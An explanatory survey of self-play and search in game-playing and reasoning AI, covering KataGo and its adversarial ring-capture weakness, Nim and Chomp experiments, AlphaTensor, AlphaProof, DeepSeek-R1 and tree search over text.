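After training on a million batches of 2,048 positions, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go when both used 800 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested whether errors in the learned model would build up in longer searches. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but it kept up with AlphaZero even when both searched for 10 seconds. In Atari video games, which MuZero also learned, more search helped much less, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggest that the model may be less accurate for Atari.

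A program can even learn Go without using search during training. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents QZero, which learns the game from scratch with a network that estimates the value of each move. It trained for five months on modest hardware.

### Reproducing the result at lower cost

DeepMind did not release its programs, so other developers had to rebuild them from the papers. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's version, which was trained with 2,000 GPUs and 20 million self-play games. An early version won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 professionals. It had 50 seconds per move on a single GPU, while the professionals had no time limit. Facebook's developers had changed the code during this version's training, so they could not reproduce it exactly. They later trained a new version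 from scratch that was about 150 points stronger.

The reproduction also found weaknesses that the AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't mention. AlphaGo Zero's training had progressed smoothly, but the strength of ELF OpenGo's networks varied a lot from one to the next. Ratings based only on games between successive networks hid a decline in the middle of the training. The program never fully mastered ladders. Doubling the number of simulations still made the final version about 200 points stronger, so it was not yet close to perfect play.

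*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes Leela Zero, another reproduction, as a community project in which volunteers donated GPU time.

KataGo needed far less computation to train than earlier programs. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that it became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on about 27 GPUs.

| Program | Hardware for self-play | Time | Total |
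|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | about 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

(Wu gives 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero, which would be about three days on 5,000 TPUs.)

Wu removed KataGo's improvements one at a time in shorter runs. The table shows how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each one.

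| Improvement | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the owner of each point and the final score | × 1.65 |
| Combining information from the whole board inside the network | × 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs, such as liberties and ladders | × 1.55 |
| Mixing long and short searches | × 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | × 1.30 |
| Forcing some simulations of unlikely moves, then leaving them out of the training target | × 1.25 |

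A single win or loss doesn't show where on the board a player went wrong. If the network also predicts who will own each of the 361 points, a mistake about one group produces an error at that group's points, which training can correct directly.

Mixing long and short searches resolves a conflict in training the network. It needs many games to learn the value, because each game provides only one result, but it also needs long searches to learn the policy, because a short search rarely changes the network's choice. KataGo therefore runs a full search on a quarter of its turns and trains only on those positions. It plays the other turns quickly to finish the game.

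Multiplying the six factors gives a speedup of about nine times. Wu considers this an underestimate, because several of the improvements became more useful as training went on. KataGo's main run used 241 million training samples, about a sixth as many as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

### The best programs in 2026

KataGo's training continued after the original run, and by 2022 its latest networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as many as that run, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). An even larger type of network followed in May 2024. According to the KataGo training site, it runs more slowly than the previous type but should be stronger given the same amount of time.

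In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's strongest player, played three games in Seoul against KataGo. He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not search during Shin's turns.

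Shin lost the first game badly but won the second by 4.5 points. He began the second game with a long, well-known corner sequence, which settled part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He also won the third game, by 11.5 points, according to 천 (2026) in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, published in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

A two-stone handicap is consistent with a gap of 1,500 Elo points because the two measure different things. Elo describes how often a player wins from an even start, while a handicap shows how large a lead the weaker player needs to win about half the time. A player who is slightly better on every move can win nearly every even game and still be unable to make up 17 points. Three games are too few to establish the right handicap, and KataGo would probably have played better with more time.

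### What professionals learned

Professionals now study with these programs. Facebook made ELF OpenGo easier to use as a training aid and published the program's analysis of 87,000 professional games (Facebook AI, 2019). Opening play has visibly changed. Professionals used to consider an early corner invasion at the 3-3 point premature, but it became a standard move after AlphaGo Master played it.

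In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured how superhuman programs affected human play, using 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used one such program to compare the expected result of each move with that of the program's own choice. The quality of human moves rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often made moves that nobody had played before, and these moves were better than earlier new moves had been.

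*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that players have also converged on fewer patterns. Professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised.

Cerioli and colleagues measure how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. They use KataGo to predict who will own each point. They then add a stone at a random place and record which groups and open areas change together. From many such tests they calculate "tension", which is high when one move can affect many parts of the board.

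In professional games, tension was roughly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its earlier level. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that players learned from the programs to leave more of the board unsettled. General improvement in play is unlikely to explain the rise, because experts' games have less tension than beginners' games.

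The conclusion is plausible for the years after 2016, when professionals began to train with the new programs. It fits the start of the rise less well. In 2009, programs still needed a handicap of about six stones to beat a professional on the full board, so professionals could have learned little from them. Some professional habits have also moved away from those in the study's computer tournament games. Modern professionals play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones than their predecessors did, while the tournament programs do the opposite.

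Complicated positions are harder for people than for programs. In balanced games, people make more errors as fights accumulate through the late middle game, while the programs' error rates stay low.

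## Where self-play leaves gaps

The matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, together with the later programs' wins over AlphaGo, established that these programs play better than people in ordinary games. People often confuse this with two further claims, that the programs are close to perfect play and that they judge every position reliably. A match can't establish either. The human players were not perfect, so beating them doesn't show how close the programs are to perfect play. Both sides in a match also try to play well, so the games test the programs only on the kinds of position that good players reach.

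### Training an opponent against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested reliability by training a program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. It learned much as AlphaZero did, with three changes:

1. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and it trained only on its own moves.
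2. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could look up the network's output for any position, but it had no access to the weights.
3. It started with random weights, so a strong opponent would have beaten it every time. Its first opponents were therefore early versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions that searched more.

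The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo. It won on a scoring technicality. KataGo controlled most of the board, but the adversary had left some stones there that any human would regard as dead. Under Tromp and Taylor's scoring, KataGo could not count the empty points around these stones unless it captured them before the game ended. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed too, ending the game and winning with its small corner. When KataGo was patched with a rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

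### A ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo, which found a more serious weakness. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's own groups, then surrounds the ring from the outside, fills its liberties and captures it. Here is a simplified position just before the capture, with KataGo as Black and x marking an empty point.

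```
W W W W W W W
W B B B B B W
W B W W W B W
W B W · W B W
W B W W x B W
W B B B B B W
W W W W W W W
```

White plays x, the ring's last liberty, and captures all 16 black stones. Black can't save them by playing x first, because the ring would then have no liberty, while White's inner group would still have one in the centre.

The rings in the actual games are larger, and KataGo has plenty of time to react. It doesn't react because it evaluates the ring as safe. Its estimated chance of winning is typically over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

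The table shows the results against KataGo without the rule about passing. The adversary used 600 visits (simulations) per move in all these games.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits, and ten million take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search helps, but not enough to make KataGo safe. (With only 50 games each, the difference between the last two rows could be chance.)

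Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it. Elo ratings can't represent this kind of cycle.

People can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

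Other Go programs share this weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because it had adapted so closely to KataGo's habits. According to a comment on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, other programs misjudge the same final positions but may happen to play moves along the way that spoil the plan. Human players who set up the ring more carefully have also beaten FineArt and Sai.

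### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's developer, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version with just 32 visits per move. But after more training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

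Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo with this defence, and also tested two others. For one of these, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary learned to beat the improved KataGo. For the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points of the board directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones.

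| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Stones as a gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring, further training | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
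| Vision transformer | Ring, further training | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences stopped the attacks that KataGo had trained against. After nine rounds, it lost only a few percent of its games to earlier adversaries. The defences also made new attacks harder, as the 4% in the table shows. Neither covered every variation of the ring, though Tseng and colleagues note that these variations make little difference to a human defender.

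The transformer hardly helped. It won two of three games against professionals, but it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. The experiment doesn't rule out that a much larger transformer would do better.

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but superko forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu writes that the network's predictions in these positions don't change with the superko rule, even though the rule is part of its input. He estimates that the choice between superko rules makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The same shape occurs in normal games, where it is usually harmless, so the network has apparently learned to treat it as safe without learning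 the exception. Because the mistake is only two or three moves deep, search corrects it more easily than the mistake with the ring.

Finding new attacks to train against takes much more computation than learning to defend against known ones. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to find attacks, or training many different players against each other instead of copies of a single one.

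### Why more self-play leaves the error in place

In self-play, the network learns values for its own style of play. If neither player ever attacks a large ring, the rings survive and the network learns that they are safe. This is true between these two players but false against an opponent who does attack.

The random noise in AlphaGo Zero's searches is unlikely to reveal such an error, because capturing a ring takes a long series of coordinated moves. If the network rates the ring as safe, it rates each of these moves as a wasted turn, and trying a single one at random isn't enough to show that the ring can be captured.

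Large rings are also rare. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons arise in fewer than one game in 1,000. A program that lost every one of those games but was otherwise equal to its opponent would win 49.95% of its games instead of 50%, a difference of a third of an Elo point. AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test of each new network could not detect a difference that small. Wu suspects that judging rings correctly requires a more complicated calculation, and that learning it isn't worth the network's capacity while rings are so rare.

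The few rings that do occur also vary. Wu lists differences in the ring's size, eyes and liberties and in the state of the group inside, among others. These differences can all be combined, so self-play may produce very few examples of any particular case.

The repairs partly support this explanation. Adding rings to fewer than one training game in 1,000 was enough to stop the original attack. But training on some rings did not teach the network to handle all of them, so their rarity is only part of the problem. The network also generalises poorly from one ring to another.

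### Ladders

Ladders, which AlphaGo Zero learned late, are hard for a different reason. A person can follow the zigzag and check for a stone in its path, but a network has to recognise the outcome from a pattern that may stretch across the whole board.

Search doesn't solve this while the policy is weak, because the policy must be very good before it can read ladders to the end. If it gives the correct move a probability of 90% at each step of a 50-move ladder, it plays the whole ladder correctly with a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per move, the probability is about 61%.

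But ladders come up very often. A program that misreads them keeps losing games to versions of itself that read them better, so self-play produces the examples it needs. Even so, ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders. AlphaGo and KataGo avoided much of the difficulty because they received ladder results as input.

### Nim, a small game with a simple rule

Go has so many positions that self-play will probably leave some gaps. Self-play can also fail in Nim, a tiny game with a complete and simple solution.

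Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, we write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying, so that each column gives 0 if it has an even number of ones and 1 if it has an odd number. The result is the nim-sum. Under perfect play, the player to move loses if the nim-sum is zero and wins otherwise.

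Here is the calculation for heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

```
3 =  0 1 1
4 =  1 0 0
5 =  1 0 1
     -----
     0 1 0
```

The nim-sum is not zero, so the player to move can win. She needs to make every column even, which she can do only by reducing the heap of 3 to 1. If her opponent then takes the whole heap of 5, heaps of 1 and 4 remain. She reduces the 4 to 1, the opponent has to take one of the two remaining counters, and she takes the other.

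The rule works for any number of heaps. If all columns are even, any move changes at least one digit of one heap and makes that column odd. If some columns are odd, the player picks a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flips its digits in all the odd columns. This move is legal because it makes the heap smaller, and it leaves every column even. A player who does this every time eventually leaves the empty board, whose nim-sum is zero.

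A neural network can represent this rule. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights were set directly from the rule, without training. The network covers three heaps of up to seven counters and handles all 512 positions correctly.

### What self-play learned about Nim

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They used a recurrent network, which reads the heaps as a sequence, and gave the search 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move. The last column shows how often the trained network correctly predicted whether the player to move was winning.

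| Starting heaps | Positions | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | about 50% |

Even the 90% score is weak evidence that the network learned the rule. Of the 3,840 positions, 3,456 are wins for the player to move, so a network that called every position a win would also score 90%. The network's moves are more informative. They were far better than random with five heaps but hardly better with seven.

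In the opening position, the five-heap network gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, taking the whole heap of 9. But if we remove two counters from the heap of 7, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of 9. The network instead gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. In a search of more than four million simulations, only about nine tried the winning move. The search sometimes recovered from a bad policy, as it did in one six-heap position after 65,536 simulations, but only when the network had given the wrong move a lower probability.

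Zhou and Riis use this to distinguish a champion, who gets the best possible result from the opening position, from an expert, who finds the best move in every position. A champion can memorise a few good openings and steer the game towards familiar positions. Self-play encourages this because it produces those positions most often.

They also ran two control experiments on the five-heap board. In the first, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position. The table's policy chose the best move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network's. In the second, they kept the network but changed the game so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy in that game is to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. The difficulty therefore comes from the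 combination of a neural network and the nim-sum, not from self-play alone.

The nim-sum is hard to learn because partial information about it is useless. Suppose we know the sizes of two out of three heaps, each with up to seven counters. Whatever those sizes are, exactly one of the eight possible sizes of the third heap makes the position lost. In Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead. A network can start with such rough estimates and refine them, but in Nim it has no useful estimate to refine until it has learned almost the whole rule.

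A small change to the input can help. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* shows results from Riis's later work, in which a network learns much better when it also sees the previous position. If the previous nim-sum was zero and the opponent has just reduced a heap from 6 to 3, the new nim-sum is the nim-sum of 6 and 3, whatever the other heaps contain, so the network doesn't have to combine all the heaps. The Nim experiments show that having few positions doesn't make a game easy to learn. They don't prove that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim, and Zhou and Riis don't claim that they do.

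A computer can list all 645,120 positions of seven-heap Nim in a moment. Go has more than 10^164 times as many, yet networks trained by self-play learn it far better. A network needs positions that look alike to usually have similar values. This is mostly true in Go, with exceptions such as the rings, but in Nim, removing one counter can turn almost any won position into a lost one.

### Checking programs against perfect play

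In a solved game, a solver can check every move a program makes. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) did this for Connect Four and Chomp in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square of a rectangular board and removing it together with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the top left square loses. The 9-by-10 board has about 92,000 positions and the 10-by-11 board about 353,000.

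The table shows how often an AlphaZero-style program chose a best move in 60 games against itself and in a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

| Game | In full games | In random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 59% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 61% | 50% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47% | 40% |

Each of the 60 games in every row contained at least one mistake. The Connect Four figures somewhat overstate the program's mistakes, because the solver counts only the fastest win as best. But the program also turned winning positions into draws and losses. On square Chomp boards, where the first player can win by making the position symmetrical and then mirroring her opponent's moves, it matched the solver on every winning turn in the sample games.

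Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training targets. On the 10-by-11 board, the program now made no mistakes in 60 full games, but it still found a best move in only 29 of 35 random positions. In Zhou and Riis's terms, it played like a champion but not like an expert. Adding earlier positions to the input, which had helped in Nim, did not help in Chomp.

These were small experiments, and their error rates can't be used to estimate KataGo's. But they show that a program can become strong through self-play and still make many mistakes that only a solver would notice. Highly trained programs make such mistakes too. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between the chess programs Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela Chess Zero, which follows AlphaZero's method, did not find the checkmate after searching more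 than a million positions.

### How far the best Go programs are from perfect

The largest solved Go boards have 30 points, so no solver can check play on the full board. We can show that a program is imperfect by finding a better one, as when AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, but this gives only a minimum for how far the weaker program is from perfect play.

Judgments of individual positions change as well. AlphaGo misjudged its position after move 78 of its fourth game against Lee, and KataGo's later analysis of that game isn't final either. Agreement between programs is weaker evidence than it seems, because programs trained in similar ways can share a mistake, as they do with rings of stones.

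Handicap games measure a gap in points, but only between two imperfect players. If Shin Jin-seo's two-stone handicap exactly offset KataGo's greater strength, he would lose about 17 more points than KataGo over a game. The second game of their match lasted 290 moves (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*) and the third lasted 221 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Each player therefore made between 110 and 145 moves per game, so the difference would be between 0.12 and 0.15 points per move.

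That makes Shin look very close to KataGo, but both could still lose many points compared with perfect play, so the handicap needed against a perfect player is unknown. That handicap also might not measure the distance from perfect play well, because perfect play assumes a perfect opponent and so doesn't include setting the traps a stronger player needs to catch up after giving a handicap.

### How much rare failures matter

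The rings are largely unimportant to someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games. If rings arise in fewer than one game in 1,000, they barely affect KataGo's average strength or its usefulness for analysis. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

The reply fails when an opponent tries to reach the rare position. A ring arises by accident in fewer than 0.1% of games, but the adversary used it to win 97% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. An error that is rare in self-play can therefore still lose many games. Its rarity may even have helped to hide it. KataGo had been public for three years, with many professional users, before Wang and colleagues found the weakness.

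Professionals also have good reason not to test such positions. According to 羊城晚报's report on Shin's second game, when a program does not respond to a threat against one of its unsettled groups, the opponent can be almost certain that the program has a reply ready. That assumption is sensible in most games, but when KataGo does not respond to an attack on a large ring, it may have failed to detect the danger.

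## What carried over from Go to other sequential decisions

Apart from its size, Go suits search and self-play very well:

- A program can apply the rules exactly, so it always knows which position a move leads to.
- Both players see the whole board, unlike in poker or Stratego.
- Every finished game has a clear winner, and a program can work out who it is.
- The players have opposite aims, so a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. It wins about half its games at every stage of training and can learn from the difference between wins and losses.

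Few other problems meet all four conditions. When researchers applied AlphaGo's methods elsewhere, much of their work was finding substitutes for the missing conditions, especially the opponent.

### Matrix multiplication as a game

Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

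Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such shortcuts into a game for one player. Their program, AlphaTensor, builds on AlphaZero. A simpler problem shows the idea. Suppose we want to calculate a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂. We can write down which products we need:

```
      b₁  b₂
a₁     1   1
a₂     1   1
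```

Removing the ones separately takes four multiplications. But the sum equals (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂), so a single multiplication removes all four.

A matrix product consists of several such sums, so the grid becomes a three-dimensional block of numbers, called a tensor. For 4-by-4 matrices it has 16 × 16 × 16 entries, of which 64 are ones and the rest zeros. The game works like this:

- **State:** the tensor that remains.
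- **Move:** three lists of 16 numbers. Multiplying them together in every combination gives a tensor, which the program subtracts from the state. Each move stands for one multiplication in the finished algorithm.
- **Reward:** −1 per move. The game ends when every entry is zero. If the program runs out of moves first, it also loses points according to an upper bound on how many more moves it would need.

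Fawzi and colleagues put the number of possible moves at more than 10^12 for most interesting matrix sizes, compared with hundreds in Go. For example, in arithmetic modulo 2, every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, so a move for 4-by-4 matrices consists of 48 zeros and ones. That gives 2^48, or about 2.8 × 10^14, possible moves. For a game of 47 moves, b^d is about 10^679. The order of the moves doesn't matter, but dividing by the 47! possible orders still leaves about 10^620.

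AlphaTensor can't list all its moves, so its policy network proposes a sample of them and the tree search considers only those. The search also merges different sequences of moves that lead to the same tensor.

The game has exact rules, full information and a clear result, but no opponent. An untrained program would rarely reach the zero tensor, so it would have few successes to learn from. Fawzi and colleagues therefore created five million practice problems by choosing random moves and adding up their tensors, so each problem had a known solution. Training on these problems together with the real one worked much better than training on either alone. The program also played the real problem in about 100,000 equivalent forms and needed to succeed in only one.

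AlphaTensor has no opponent, so a single very good game is enough. It therefore scores a position by the better results it might lead to, whereas AlphaZero uses the average. Errors in the value network also do less harm than in Go. They can make the program miss a shorter algorithm, but any algorithm it does find is correct, because the tensor reaches zero only if the algorithm works.

In October 2022, AlphaTensor's best algorithm for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices modulo 2 needed 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49. The saving grows when we use the algorithm repeatedly on larger matrices. At 1,024 by 1,024, it takes 47^5 multiplications instead of 49^5, or 19% fewer. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the multiplications needed to multiply a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76.

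### Proofs checked by a computer

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. People usually write them with tactics, which are short commands that each carry out a step of the argument. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that treats this as a game:

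- **State:** the facts available so far and the goals still to prove.
- **Move:** a tactic, written as text.
- **Reward:** −1 per tactic, until Lean accepts the proof or time runs out.

Some tactics split a goal into subgoals. To prove "Q and P", for example, we can prove Q and P separately. Each goal needs only one good tactic, but every subgoal needs a proof, just as a solution tree for Go needs only one good move for the player but must cover every reply by the opponent. If one subgoal takes two more tactics and the other takes five, AlphaProof's value for the position is −5, because it counts only the longest branch. The search also favours the subgoal that looks hardest, since a single unprovable subgoal makes the whole attempt fail.

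Hubert and colleagues give no figure for the size of the search space. A tactic can be any text, so the branching factor b has no natural value. AlphaProof samples a few tactics at each position and more at positions the search visits often. It merges tactics that lead to the same state in Lean. Because it has no opponent waiting for a move, it can keep one search tree for the whole proof and return to any earlier position.

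Finding suitable problems was harder. All Go games start from the same empty board, but every theorem is a different starting position, and people had written relatively few problems in Lean. A language model therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove even the inaccurate statements.

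AlphaProof then needed a substitute for an opponent of equal strength. A scheduling program filled this role by prioritizing new problems and problems that AlphaProof solved on only some attempts over those it always or never solved.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, whereas AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. The main reinforcement learning run took about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating the problems took another 100,000.

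When a problem is hard, AlphaProof can also continue training on variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of these variants. The table shows the share of problems solved in two sets: past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry, and problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
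|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times longer added 10 to 12 percentage points. Training on variants added another 15 to 17 points, but used up to 1,000 times as much compute as the longer search.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved, but neither of the combinatorics problems. People translated the problems into Lean, and each solution took two to three days. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. According to Hassabis, a version of Google's Gemini, a general language model, reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

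### Reasoning in text

Language models can also solve mathematical problems in ordinary text, by writing out their reasoning before giving an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how a Chinese company trained its models to do this. In game terms, the state is the problem and the text so far, and a move adds one token. The reward for the company's first model, R1-Zero, depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format.

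The method has no tree search and no value network. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training compares them with one another:

```
advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation
```

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so the questions have to be about as hard as it can manage.

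The first AlphaGo's policy network learned from self-play in much the same way. Training R1-Zero this way raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

DeepSeek's researchers had also tried Monte Carlo tree search. They divided answers into steps, searched for solutions using a value model, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results, much as AlphaGo Zero did. They give two reasons why this failed to keep improving the model. Text has an "exponentially larger search space" than chess, and limiting how far the search could expand each position left the model stuck with mediocre solutions. Training a value model to judge individual steps was also hard.

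The first reason is less convincing than it sounds. We can compare the sizes by assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of 8,793 tokens, the average R1 used on a set of competition problems.

| Task | Moves per turn | Length | b^d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 250 | 150 | 10^360 |
| 4-by-4 matrices modulo 2 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 47 | 10^679 |
| Competition problem in text | 100,000 | 8,793 | 10^43,965 |

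Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and a trained language model gives them almost no probability. AlphaTensor also had far more possible moves per turn than a language model has possible next tokens. So the size of the tree alone can't explain why search failed in text.

The second reason fits the other cases better. In Lean, an invalid step produces an error, and the remaining goals are always explicit. Text has no such check, so a wrong step may look right, and the model may also correct it later. AlphaProof's success with a value network suggests that the difficulty comes from unverified text rather than from mathematics itself.

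DeepSeek's researchers wrote that tree search can help a finished reasoning model answer questions, but that using it to improve the model repeatedly remained a challenge.

### Later attempts at searching text

Researchers have kept trying to use tree search with language models. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey from August 2026, describes two main uses, improving a finished model's answers and producing training examples. In mathematics, the searches typically use 16 to 128 rollouts, compared with 1,600 simulations per move in AlphaGo Zero's training. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search during reinforcement learning and treats 256 tokens as one move, which reduces the depth of the tree from 16,384 tokens to at most 64 moves.

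In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues identify a problem that board games don't have. Suppose a search has explored one solution method eight times, then finds two new continuations, one that rewords that method and one that uses a new method. Each has one visit, so UCT gives both the same exploration bonus, and the search can waste much of its time on rewordings. They prove that, in a simplified model, having m versions of every bad option requires about m times as much exploration in the long run.

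Go programs can recognise a repeated board exactly, AlphaTensor can compare tensors, and AlphaProof can compare states in Lean, but there is no exact test for whether two passages of text express the same idea.

Zhang and colleagues replace the visit count with an estimate of how familiar a passage is. After each visit, they label the model's internal representation of the text with random coin flips, +1 or −1, and train a small network to predict them. The best prediction after n visits is the average of n flips, whose expected square is 1/n, so an output near zero means the passage is familiar. Similar passages have similar representations, so a rewording of a visited passage counts as partly explored.

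The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics competitions for two small models, with 7 and 4 billion parameters.

| Search in training | Search when answering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| None | Standard | 27.5% | 59.7% |
| Standard | None | 22.3% | 53.3% |
| Standard | Standard | 27.8% | 62.1% |
| New counts | None | 24.3% | 54.0% |
| New counts | New counts | 32.8% | 66.5% |

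(All of these models had reinforcement learning, with or without a search.)

Standard search added six to eight points when the models used it to answer questions, but only about one point when they used it just in training. This agrees with DeepSeek's experience. The new counts helped in both cases, though the gain from training alone was still only two to three points. Some of the gain in answering may come from voting, because the search favours answers that agree with the majority, while the models without search answered each question independently. The experiments don't show whether much larger models would benefit as much.

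Search can also do harm. Before reinforcement learning, it lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.5% to 27.4%.

### Chess without search

R1-Zero's results raise the question of how much search a program needs once it has learned good judgement. Chess allows a more direct test, because researchers can switch off a program's search and measure how well it plays without it.

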